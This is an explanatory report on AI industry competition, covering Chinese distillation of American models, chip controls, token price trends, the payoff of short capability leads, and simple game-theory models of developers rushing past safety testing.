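Moonshot is especially exposed to the chip rule because overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly decisive in developing Kimi K3. If it loses access to them entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. That forecast is about compute, so it shouldn't count as evidence that safeguards against distillation work. Constantin reports that Z.ai's own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, is already partly operating. If Moonshot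 falls much further behind than Z.ai in 2027, the chip rule will be a more likely cause than distillation safeguards.

The two effects are hard to separate completely because each makes the other worse. A company that loses access to Claude has to generate more data itself, and the chip rule leaves it with less computing power to do so. Anthropic points out that restricting chips also limits distillation, since large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

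Measured lags don't yet show any effect of the crackdown. By SCSP's figures, the best Chinese model was about 9 ECI points behind the best American one in November 2025, but Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 the following summer, after Anthropic's first two disclosures. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched a two-month-old Claude model that November. Moonshot may have collected data for these models before the safeguards improved, so any effect should be easier to see in 2027 models.

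Restricted releases make the lag even harder to interpret, because a company that holds back a finished model for three months makes its followers look three months closer than they are.

### Would closing these channels create a lasting lead?

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, argues that computing power is the most important input to AI and that China has far too little. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to the paper, Chinese companies have talented researchers but stay close to the frontier by getting around chip controls and distilling American models. If the US and its allies closed both channels, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The lead could then grow, because more compute allows more experiments and better models help build their successors.

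Anthropic also argues that a longer lead would be safer, because if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best while America has a large advantage. It is wary of calling the competition a "race" because it sees no finish line.

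The paper gives no calculation for the estimate of 12 to 24 months, which depends on tighter chip controls as well as on stopping distillation. Anthropic would also profit from weaker competition. Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to China. OpenAI and Google would still be weeks or months from matching Anthropic's models, so much of the commercial pressure to hurry would remain.

Interconnected expects much less from a crackdown because a crackdown would mainly hurt the independent developers that are short of data. It cited Anthropic's not having caught large companies distilling as evidence that they depend on it less. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and later Xiaomi of doing so, which undermines that point. If the accusations are true, even companies with plenty of their own data think Claude's answers are worth taking, although they might manage without them.

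A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE thinks distillation matters less as training shifts towards reinforcement learning. He argues that if copying were enough, anyone could easily catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its outputs, and nobody has. This is a good argument that distillation can't replace a capable research team, but a company that already has such a team could still save months by copying.

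Interconnected even suggests that allowing some distillation might keep a competitor behind, on the theory that a student model can't surpass its teacher. CNAS worries instead that once one Chinese company has absorbed an ability from an American model, others can freely learn it from that company's models, so American companies can't undo the damage by blocking distillation later.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US, including smuggled chips and distillation. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. They mainly ask what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if American companies slowed down. A follower that relied on copying would soon run out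 of better models to copy, but one with strong research of its own could keep advancing.

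## How fast have token prices fallen, and for which models?

The price of matching an older model's performance has fallen sharply, but the newest models have recently become more expensive. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. By December 2024, a model that matched its score on a set of science questions cost 12 cents per million tokens. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs five to eight times as much per token as GPT-5 did thirteen months earlier.

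A claim that AI is getting cheaper could refer to any of four prices, which have moved very differently.

| Price | What has happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed level of capability | Fell 9- to 900-fold a year between 2023 and early 2025, depending on the test and the level |
| List price of the newest flagship | Mostly fell until 2025, then rose |
| Average price that businesses pay per token | Fell 41% between March and September 2026 |
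| Cost of finishing a task | Fell 5- to 10-fold a year at a fixed quality, but rose 3- to 18-fold a year for the best available result |

### A fixed level of capability

Epoch AI used six benchmarks to estimate how fast the price of a given capability falls. For each benchmark, it chose a score, such as GPT-4's, and kept only the models that reached that score at a lower price than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time, and the slope gives the annual fall. Companies charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so Epoch averaged the two prices, counting three input tokens for every output token.

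These are the models it kept for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions:

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

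Epoch's trend line through these prices falls 40-fold a year. The actual prices fell about 26-fold a year from GPT-4, the first model, to Phi 4, the last. The trend line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's.

Matching GPT-4 on this test is a low bar, because it scored only 33% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. Epoch's fitted prices imply that the price of matching GPT-4 fell about 16-fold a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and almost 80-fold a year in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers.

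Across all benchmarks and performance levels, prices fell at annual rates of 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest fall was in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a programming test. The fastest was in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and that rate is based on only four models released within seven months. The price fell about 62-fold over those months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900-fold figure comes from projecting that pace over a full year. No price in Epoch's data fell 900-fold in a year. Epoch says it is unclear whether the fastest trends will last.

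Epoch also warns that benchmarks may flatter the cheap models, since developers sometimes train on the questions.

### Why prices within each tier fell more slowly

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices have fallen 600-fold since 2020, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 to $0.10 in February 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model. Prices therefore fell about fourfold a year.

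Du also divides models into economy, mid and flagship tiers and fits an exponential curve to the input prices in each:

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−λt)

For economy models, λ is 0.629 per year, so the price halves every 1.10 years (the half-life, ln 2 / λ). Each year the price falls by a factor of e^0.629, or about 1.9, which is a 47% drop.

| Tier | Half-life | Annual fall | Share of price variation the trend explains |
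| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold | 19% |
| Mid | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold | 31% |
| Flagship | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold | 3% |

A factor of 1.9 is far below even the bottom of Epoch's range, mainly because Du doesn't hold capability fixed. Du sorts models by price and market position, and the economy tier is for those that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens. Prices within a tier can fall slowly while its models get much better. When a company launches a model that matches GPT-4 for $0.15, it joins the economy tier, and neither the economy nor the flagship trend captures the drop from GPT-4's $30.

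The half-lives are also imprecise. The tiers are not entirely consistent, since Du calls GPT-4 a flagship but also starts the mid-tier decline at its $30 price. Flagship prices show effectively no trend, because time explains very little of their variation.

### The newest flagships

OpenAI's list prices fell steeply and then rose. *Prices Tumble* reports that the company cut its token prices by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024. The recent prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* page, and the prices for several older models come from the tracking site UsagePricing and *The Unsustainable Subsidy* by the investor Tunguz (2026).

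| OpenAI model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
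| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The table leaves out some expensive models, so it makes the early decline look smoother than it was. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $150 for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

Part of the later rise also reflects a change in which model counts as the flagship. In ChatGPT, OpenAI sells Astra as GPT-6 Pro, while plain GPT-6 is a smaller model called Sol that costs $2 for input and $10 for output. Sol's output price is the same as GPT-5's, and its input price is 60% higher. So OpenAI has raised the price of its standard model only modestly, but its most capable model is now in a more expensive class.

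Anthropic's prices followed a similar path. According to its *Pricing* page, Claude Opus 4.1 costs $75 per million output tokens, Opus 5 costs $25 and Opus 5.5 costs $20. But Anthropic put its Fable models above Opus and charged $50 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 for input and $40 for output, the same prices OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies' previous top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also had identical list prices.

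Google is cheaper but has also raised prices. Google Cloud charged promotional prices of $2 for input and $10 for output for Gemini 4 Carbon until the end of November 2026, then doubled both. Prices rose even more in Google's Flash line of smaller models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model at the cheap end of Du's 600-fold fall, cost $0.10 for input. Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.50, and Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $1.50, fifteen times as much as version 2.0. Google still has a cheaper line, Flash-Lite, but its newest model costs $0.30.

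### What businesses actually pay

Ramp, which helps American businesses manage their spending, calculates an average token price from what its customers pay. Unlike list prices, this average reflects which models customers choose and what discounts they get. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported in Fortune that it fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Businesses were paying $0.48 per million for OpenAI's tokens and $0.90 for Anthropic's.

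March was the year's peak, so measuring from March gives the largest possible fall. The average also combines price cuts with changes in what people buy. OpenAI had cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% since launch, and Anthropic had also announced cuts. Some companies were steering employees towards mid-tier models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts frontier models' share of tokens at 45%, down from 53% in August but still higher than at the start of July.

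Switching to a cheaper model can lower a company's average price per token without any price cut. In April 2026, Ramp found that businesses paid $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.62 for Sonnet 4.6. A company that had used only Opus and moved half its tokens to Sonnet would have paid 19% less per token.

Businesses pay much less than the list price largely because of caching. An AI agent repeatedly sends the model the same instructions and files during a long task. The provider can store its processing of that text and charge a fraction of the usual input price when the agent reuses it. OpenAI charges $1.00 per million cached tokens for GPT-6 Astra but $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. For a customer whose tokens are 90% cached input, 8% new input and 2% output, the average price per million tokens falls by a third, from $2.70 to $1.80, leaving aside the charge for storing text. The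 list prices for new input and output fell by only a fifth.

Customers who keep an old model often miss out on falling prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found only one case in their data where a company changed the price of a closed model it was already selling. In Ramp's April figures, businesses paid $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, which was almost two years old, and $1.42 for GPT-5.5.

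Lower token prices haven't reduced total spending. Spending rose 1.65% in October to a new peak, Ramp's chief economist reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

### The cost of finishing a task

The cost of a task is the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token. Reasoning models can use many times more tokens than older models, so Epoch left them out of its price trends. Gundlach and colleagues included them, and calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it needed to complete a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

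Among models that offered the best value when they came out, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for fixing real software was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and is too uncertain to rule out a rise in cost. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower than Epoch's because they count extra tokens, leave out the technology's earliest years and include many more models.

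Prices fell much faster for the most capable models. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A new capability may therefore lose most of its price in its first year or so, and much less later.

Running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks has become more expensive, with costs rising 3- to 18-fold a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer requires a hundred times as many, the cost of that answer rises tenfold. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles.

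Some apparent progress in AI comes from spending more per question. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond fell by about half. It fell much less in mathematics and software, so higher spending explains only a small part of the gains there.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should compare the price of a completed task, according to the software company CloudZero. He was right, though the argument also suited a company launching an expensive model. In the US government's tests of DeepSeek V3.1, an American model had already done similar work for less overall.

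### What made capability cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes of falling prices by comparing open-weight models with the rest. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and a falling price should mostly reflect better technology. They remove the effect of hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, and attribute the rest of the decline to better algorithms. They treat any faster decline when closed models are included as a sign of shrinking profit margins.

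Applying this method to their two largest benchmarks gives the following annual factors, which multiply to the total:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here includes distillation and better training data, which let a smaller model do the work of a larger one. It also includes mixture-of-experts designs such as DeepSeek V3's and better serving software, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these contributes because companies rarely publish what it costs them to serve a token.

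Du reaches a more extreme conclusion, attributing about 104% of the cost reduction to productivity and −0.9% to graphics chips. The productivity figure is a residual that covers everything Du's other variables fail to explain, which could easily include lower profit margins, so the result doesn't mean newer chips were useless.

Margins are the most disputed cause. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity have been selling tokens below marginal cost to win customers, in which case prices could rise again once the capacity fills. Epoch considered whether shrinking margins explained some of the fall but found no clear evidence. The table's estimates of the effect of margins are rough, since the effect is twice as large for mathematics as for science even though the same companies sell the same models for both.

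There is better evidence that companies cut prices in response to competitors. Du dates the start of the price war to May 2024, when DeepSeek launched its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's price. OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at $0.15, one cent more than DeepSeek's price. Du also finds a statistical break in the price trend that May, but tested many dates and kept the one with the strongest result, which makes the finding look more certain than it is.

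The price war had resumed by 2026. Roytburg writes that DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba were undercutting one another in China, while OpenAI's cuts made Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-weight or Chinese models, so not many American customers had switched to them. The threat of losing customers may still have held prices down, but competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is a simpler explanation for most of the fall in Ramp's average.

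### What pushed prices up in 2026

Newer flagship models are often larger and reason for longer, so they cost more to run. A memory chip shortage in 2026 also made new servers more expensive, but the studies above use data from March 2026 or earlier and can't show how much the shortage affected token prices.

Tunguz, writing in May, also attributed price changes to strategy. In his view, AI companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight and they need profits. He argued that all three leading American companies were now short of cash and needed profits because they were spending record amounts on data centres. Google's decision to end its Carbon promotion fits this account. But OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices later, even on their most capable models, which suggests that neither could ignore the other's prices for long.

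Prices have fallen most for small models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost 80 times as much.

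## Is a lead of a few months still worth paying for?

While a developer has the best model, it can charge more than its rivals. If the lead lasts four months, the profit from those months, and from customers who stay afterwards, has to repay the extra cost of getting there first. Anthropic and OpenAI earned far more in 2026 than one might expect given the price war. But their revenue hasn't closely followed their benchmark rankings, so it is hard to say how much of it came from being ahead.

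### When a lead pays for itself

Take a model that costs $1 billion to develop. While it leads, it earns $200 million a month more than it would if a rival had an equally good one. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this calculation. Suppose also that competition wipes out the profit once a rival catches up, so that the lead has to repay the whole cost. If m is the monthly premium, L the lag in months and C the cost, then

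profit = mL − C

If a rival catches up in four months, the developer loses $200 million. If the rival needs six, the developer makes $200 million.

| Cost of the model | Monthly premium | Break-even lag | Profit if matched in 4 months | Profit if matched in 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $200 million | 5 months | −$200 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 10 months | −$600 million | −$400 million |
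| $1 billion | $400 million | 2.5 months | $600 million | $1.4 billion |
| $2 billion | $200 million | 10 months | −$1.2 billion | −$800 million |
| $500 million | $200 million | 2.5 months | $300 million | $700 million |

Some real lags are shorter than the five months the imaginary model needs to break even, and some are longer. Google took 103 days to match GPT-5, in which time the imaginary model would earn back only about $680 million. DeepSeek took eight months on CAISI's tests, which would leave a profit of $600 million. Whether a lead pays off therefore depends on how soon the rival that customers would actually switch to catches up.

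The premium also has to be profit, not just revenue. Raising prices for existing customers costs the developer almost nothing, but serving extra customers takes chips and electricity. If that extra cost took up 40% of the $200 million, the break-even lag would rise from five months to more than eight.

The result depends most on the assumption that the premium vanishes as soon as a rival catches up. If half of the remaining premium disappears each month instead, the developer collects another $200 million in total, and a four-month lead just breaks even. If only a tenth disappears each month, the developer collects another $1.8 billion, so keeping customers can matter much more than staying ahead for another month or two.

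### "We have no moat"

Investors use Warren Buffett's word "moat" for whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. In April 2023 a senior Google engineer, Luke Sernau, circulated a memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

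Sernau wrote just after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked. Within weeks, outsiders had run it on a laptop and trained it to hold a conversation for a few hundred dollars. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments. Sernau thought people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also thought secrecy was pointless while Google's researchers kept leaving for its competitors.

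Sernau's evidence that free models were nearly as good was weak. One of them, Vicuna, had supposedly matched Google's chatbot, but GPT-4 had graded the comparison, and Sernau himself called the method suspect. Gudibande and colleagues soon found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs had mostly learned its style. Sernau was more accurate about how quickly knowledge spreads than about what people would pay for.

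Arbel and Tokson cite the memo in their case against durable leads, along with an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI isn't well suited to natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could, as with water pipes. Training costs push AI in that direction, since training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion. But every answer uses computing power, so a company's costs keep rising as it grows, and at least three American companies have found enough customers to fund frontier models. If several companies can survive, Arbel and Tokson's warning against over-investing in a benefit that others can take deserves some weight.

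Many customers treat models as interchangeable. According to Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, companies often use both Claude and OpenAI's models, and move work between them when a new release does a particular task better. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The average price businesses paid rose when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and when OpenAI launched Sol, but Roytburg reports that both increases faded.

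Competition has also reduced Anthropic's revenue directly. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the company estimates that price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters reduced its revenue by about $600 million. That is less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue.

### What the leaders earned in 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI discloses much less, so its first two figures in the table are estimates, worked back from third-quarter revenue in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and a second-quarter growth rate from 东方财富网 (2026), a Chinese financial site.

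| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth | OpenAI's revenue | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | | about $5.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | about $6.7 billion | 18% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $10.0 billion | nearly 50% |

Anthropic went from earning less than OpenAI to earning about 70% more in a single quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in about a year.

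Yet Anthropic wasn't leading on Epoch's index when its revenue took off. It led in coding agents, though OpenAI's Codex CLI came out in April 2025, only two months after Claude Code. A lead that short would look worthless in the payback calculation, but the two products weren't equally good. Cloutier and colleagues say Codex was still comparatively crude at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was outscoring Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks. In August 2026 they still used Fable for their own daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the same kind of test. They attribute this to the software around Claude and to the gap between benchmarks and real work.

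Ramp's data give a rough idea of what this preference is worth. Anthropic charged businesses nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI throughout the year. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage charges in the first nine months of 2026. At OpenAI's September prices, the same tokens would have brought in about $12 billion less, or $1.4 billion a month.

That figure is probably far too high an estimate of the premium. Anthropic's customers buy more of the large, expensive models, which also cost more to run, and Ramp covers only some American businesses. But even a quarter of it would exceed the $200 million in the invented example. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power and that this edge is shrinking.

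Anthropic's growth slowed when its models disappointed users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a rough patch in practical quality, when users disliked three successive Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also links the rebound to newer models.

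A better model can win business within a quarter, but OpenAI's rebound didn't last long. Its annualised revenue, the current sales pace extended over twelve months, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company had released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but price cuts may have cancelled out growth in usage. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to about $81 billion at the end of October.

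Open-weight and Chinese models have taken few customers directly, but Ramp's figure of 3.6% of businesses probably leaves out a lot of indirect use. A company that pays for Cursor may be running a model derived from Moonshot's Kimi without considering itself a Moonshot customer, and Sequoia Capital believes most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Followers may therefore account for a large share of tokens but only a small share of revenue.

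### Why customers stay

PitchBook (June 2026) estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, or 170% at most. This measure is a group of customers' current spending as a share of what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. Anthropic's accounts put it at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers leave whenever a rival catches up. But the whole market was growing extremely fast. A customer that had used only Anthropic, then multiplied its AI budget by twenty and gave half of it to OpenAI, would still count as a tenfold increase for Anthropic.

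Integration is part of the reason customers stay with a model. A company using Claude Code may have written reusable instructions for it and connected it to internal files and tools. Switching to another model would mean redoing and testing some of that work. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks customers switch models less readily than press coverage suggests, and says many companies set up an open model once and never replace it. This reluctance to switch can also hurt a leader, because a customer satisfied with a cheap model may ignore the next expensive one. Lambert still pays for the most capable model, and expects leaders to keep finding more valuable tasks that open models can't yet do.

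Computing power also protects a leader, because a rival with an equally good model can't take the leader's customers without enough chips to serve them. Chips were so scarce in the third quarter that Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. This was the main reason it made an operating loss. Google is better protected because it designs its own chips, some of which it supplies to Anthropic. A developer that publishes its weights can avoid this problem, because companies such as Fireworks will supply the chips and serve the model.

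Trust matters most where the follower is Chinese. American hosts address the worry about privacy by offering Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promising not to keep customers' data. These measures don't address Sequoia's other worry, that a developer could train a hidden behaviour into a model and nobody could rule it out by examining the weights. American developers lose trust as well. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

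The evidence that data protects a lead is weaker. Leading companies can learn from huge numbers of conversations and coding sessions, but Lambert is struck by how little their advantages in user data, purchased data and computing power have widened their lead over open models.

Anthropic also depends on a few large buyers. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers that large can afford to test every new model and bargain hard.

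### Pioneers and imitators in older industries

Imitation was cheaper than innovation in other industries long before AI. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%.

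The cost of following relative to leading affects the payback calculation because a developer that doesn't lead must still pay to follow if it wants to stay in business. If leading costs $1 billion and following costs $650 million, the extra cost of leading is only $350 million, and a premium of $200 million a month repays that in less than two months. If following costs only $150 million, the extra cost is $850 million and the lead must last more than four months to break even. Distillation can therefore weaken the case for leading both by shortening the lead and by making following cheaper.

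AI followers probably spend less than 65% of what the leader spent, though nobody has measured this properly. DeepSeek V3 seems to have cost several times less to train than the model it nearly matched, but that comparison leaves out other costs, whereas Mansfield and his co-authors counted everything from research to factories and marketing.

Lieberman and Montgomery's review *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) cites Mansfield's finding that competitors usually had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. The speed of leaks in AI is therefore not very unusual. AI is unusual because rivals can turn the information into a competing product in a few months, without first building a specialised factory.

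The 1993 study by Golder and Tellis is the most discouraging. Across 50 product categories, nearly half of pioneers failed, and pioneers' average market share was only 10%. The companies that led their markets early in the growth phase entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, yet their average share was 28% and only 8% of them failed. AI has followed this pattern so far. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI used it to overtake Google, and Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI. These results are a reason to doubt that being first secures a market permanently. However, Golder and Tellis compared companies that entered a market years apart, so their study doesn't show whether a four-month lead on one model repays its cost.

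### Do followers discourage investment?

Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from something others paid for. Suppose a $1 billion model would eventually be worth a combined $3 billion to its own users and those of cheaper copies, but its developer can collect only $800 million before the copies arrive. The developer won't build it, even though everyone together would be $2 billion better off. If this happened often, fast following would slow progress at the frontier, and followers would soon have less to copy.

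Sequoia Capital proposes that leading companies sell approved Western developers the right to train on their outputs, after a delay and for specified abilities. In this example, $200 million in fees would make the model break even. But the buyers' models would compete with the leader's, so the fees would also have to make up for a shorter lead.

Spending shows no sign of slowing. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025. It has committed to another $895 billion, of which $70 billion is due within a year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Tully found that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 70% of the contracts on a slightly earlier list worth $630 billion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines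 to watch* (2026) warned that the company's lead could be fleeting because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

These sums don't prove that free-riding is harmless, since the companies might have spent even more if nobody could copy them. They could also be spending too much. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had lowered its target from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The reasons included doubts about how soon the spending on computing would pay off and a fall in technology shares.

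Some of the investment also makes sense only if leads start to last longer. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A company that believes this won't judge a model by the extra sales from a four-month lead.

Most of the committed money is for computing capacity, though, and capacity doesn't lose its value when a rival matches Anthropic's best model. Anthropic can use the same chips to train the next version or to serve customers who don't need the best one. So the $895 billion is better evidence that Anthropic expects enormous demand for AI than that it expects to stay ahead.

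## Do short leads weaken the incentive to rush ahead of a rival?

A short lead weakens the incentive to rush if rushing puts the developer itself at risk and it would lose little by coming second. Simple models of two developers support this, and in one, each firm may wait for the other to go first. The argument fails if a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive advantage. Evidence from late 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research has made such growth harder to rule out.

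### A two-developer example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers are close to releasing equally good models. Each can rush or wait to finish its tests. Rushing carries a 10% chance of an accident that wipes out the developer's own payoff, and waiting cuts the chance to 5%. If only one rushes, it comes first and earns 100, while the other earns 20. If both make the same choice, they tie and earn 60 each.

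The table gives the expected payoff for each combination of choices. A developer that rushes while its rival waits can expect 90% of 100, or 90. In the second row, fast following has narrowed the gap between the payoffs, to 62 for the first developer and 58 for the second.

| Payoffs for first and second | Rival waits: rush | Rival waits: wait | Rival rushes: rush | Rival rushes: wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
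| 100 and 20 | **90** | 57 | **54** | 19 |
| 62 and 58 | 55.8 | **57** | 54 | **55.1** |

With the large advantage, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and expect 54 each, although they would expect 57 each if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the small advantage, each does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and there is no dilemma.

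The switch happens when the gap between first and second is about 6.3 to 6.7. In that range, each developer does best by copying the other.

How small the advantage must be to deter developers from rushing depends on how dangerous rushing is. If rushing raised the chance of an accident only from 5% to 6%, both developers would rush even for the gap between 62 and 58. A company that thinks its final month of testing does little to prevent accidents will skip it for a tiny gain.

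Accidents might also hurt the rival, for example by causing a public backlash against all AI companies. If either developer's accident wiped out both payoffs, every number in the table would fall, but the best choices would stay the same, because the rival's accident risk would shrink a developer's payoff by the same proportion whether it rushed or waited. The mutual loss from rushing would rise from 3 to about 5.6 each. Neither developer counts harm to anyone else, so even when both prefer to wait, they may not wait long enough for the public's good.

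### When one side's haste endangers both

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a similar choice between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated programme. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as new weapons or AI that nobody controls.

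If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than 50%. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, suppose x is 0.2 and c is 10. With payoffs of 100 and 20, a country gains 24 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate. With payoffs of 62 and 58, it gains only 1.2, and a country that expects the other to hold back will hold back too.

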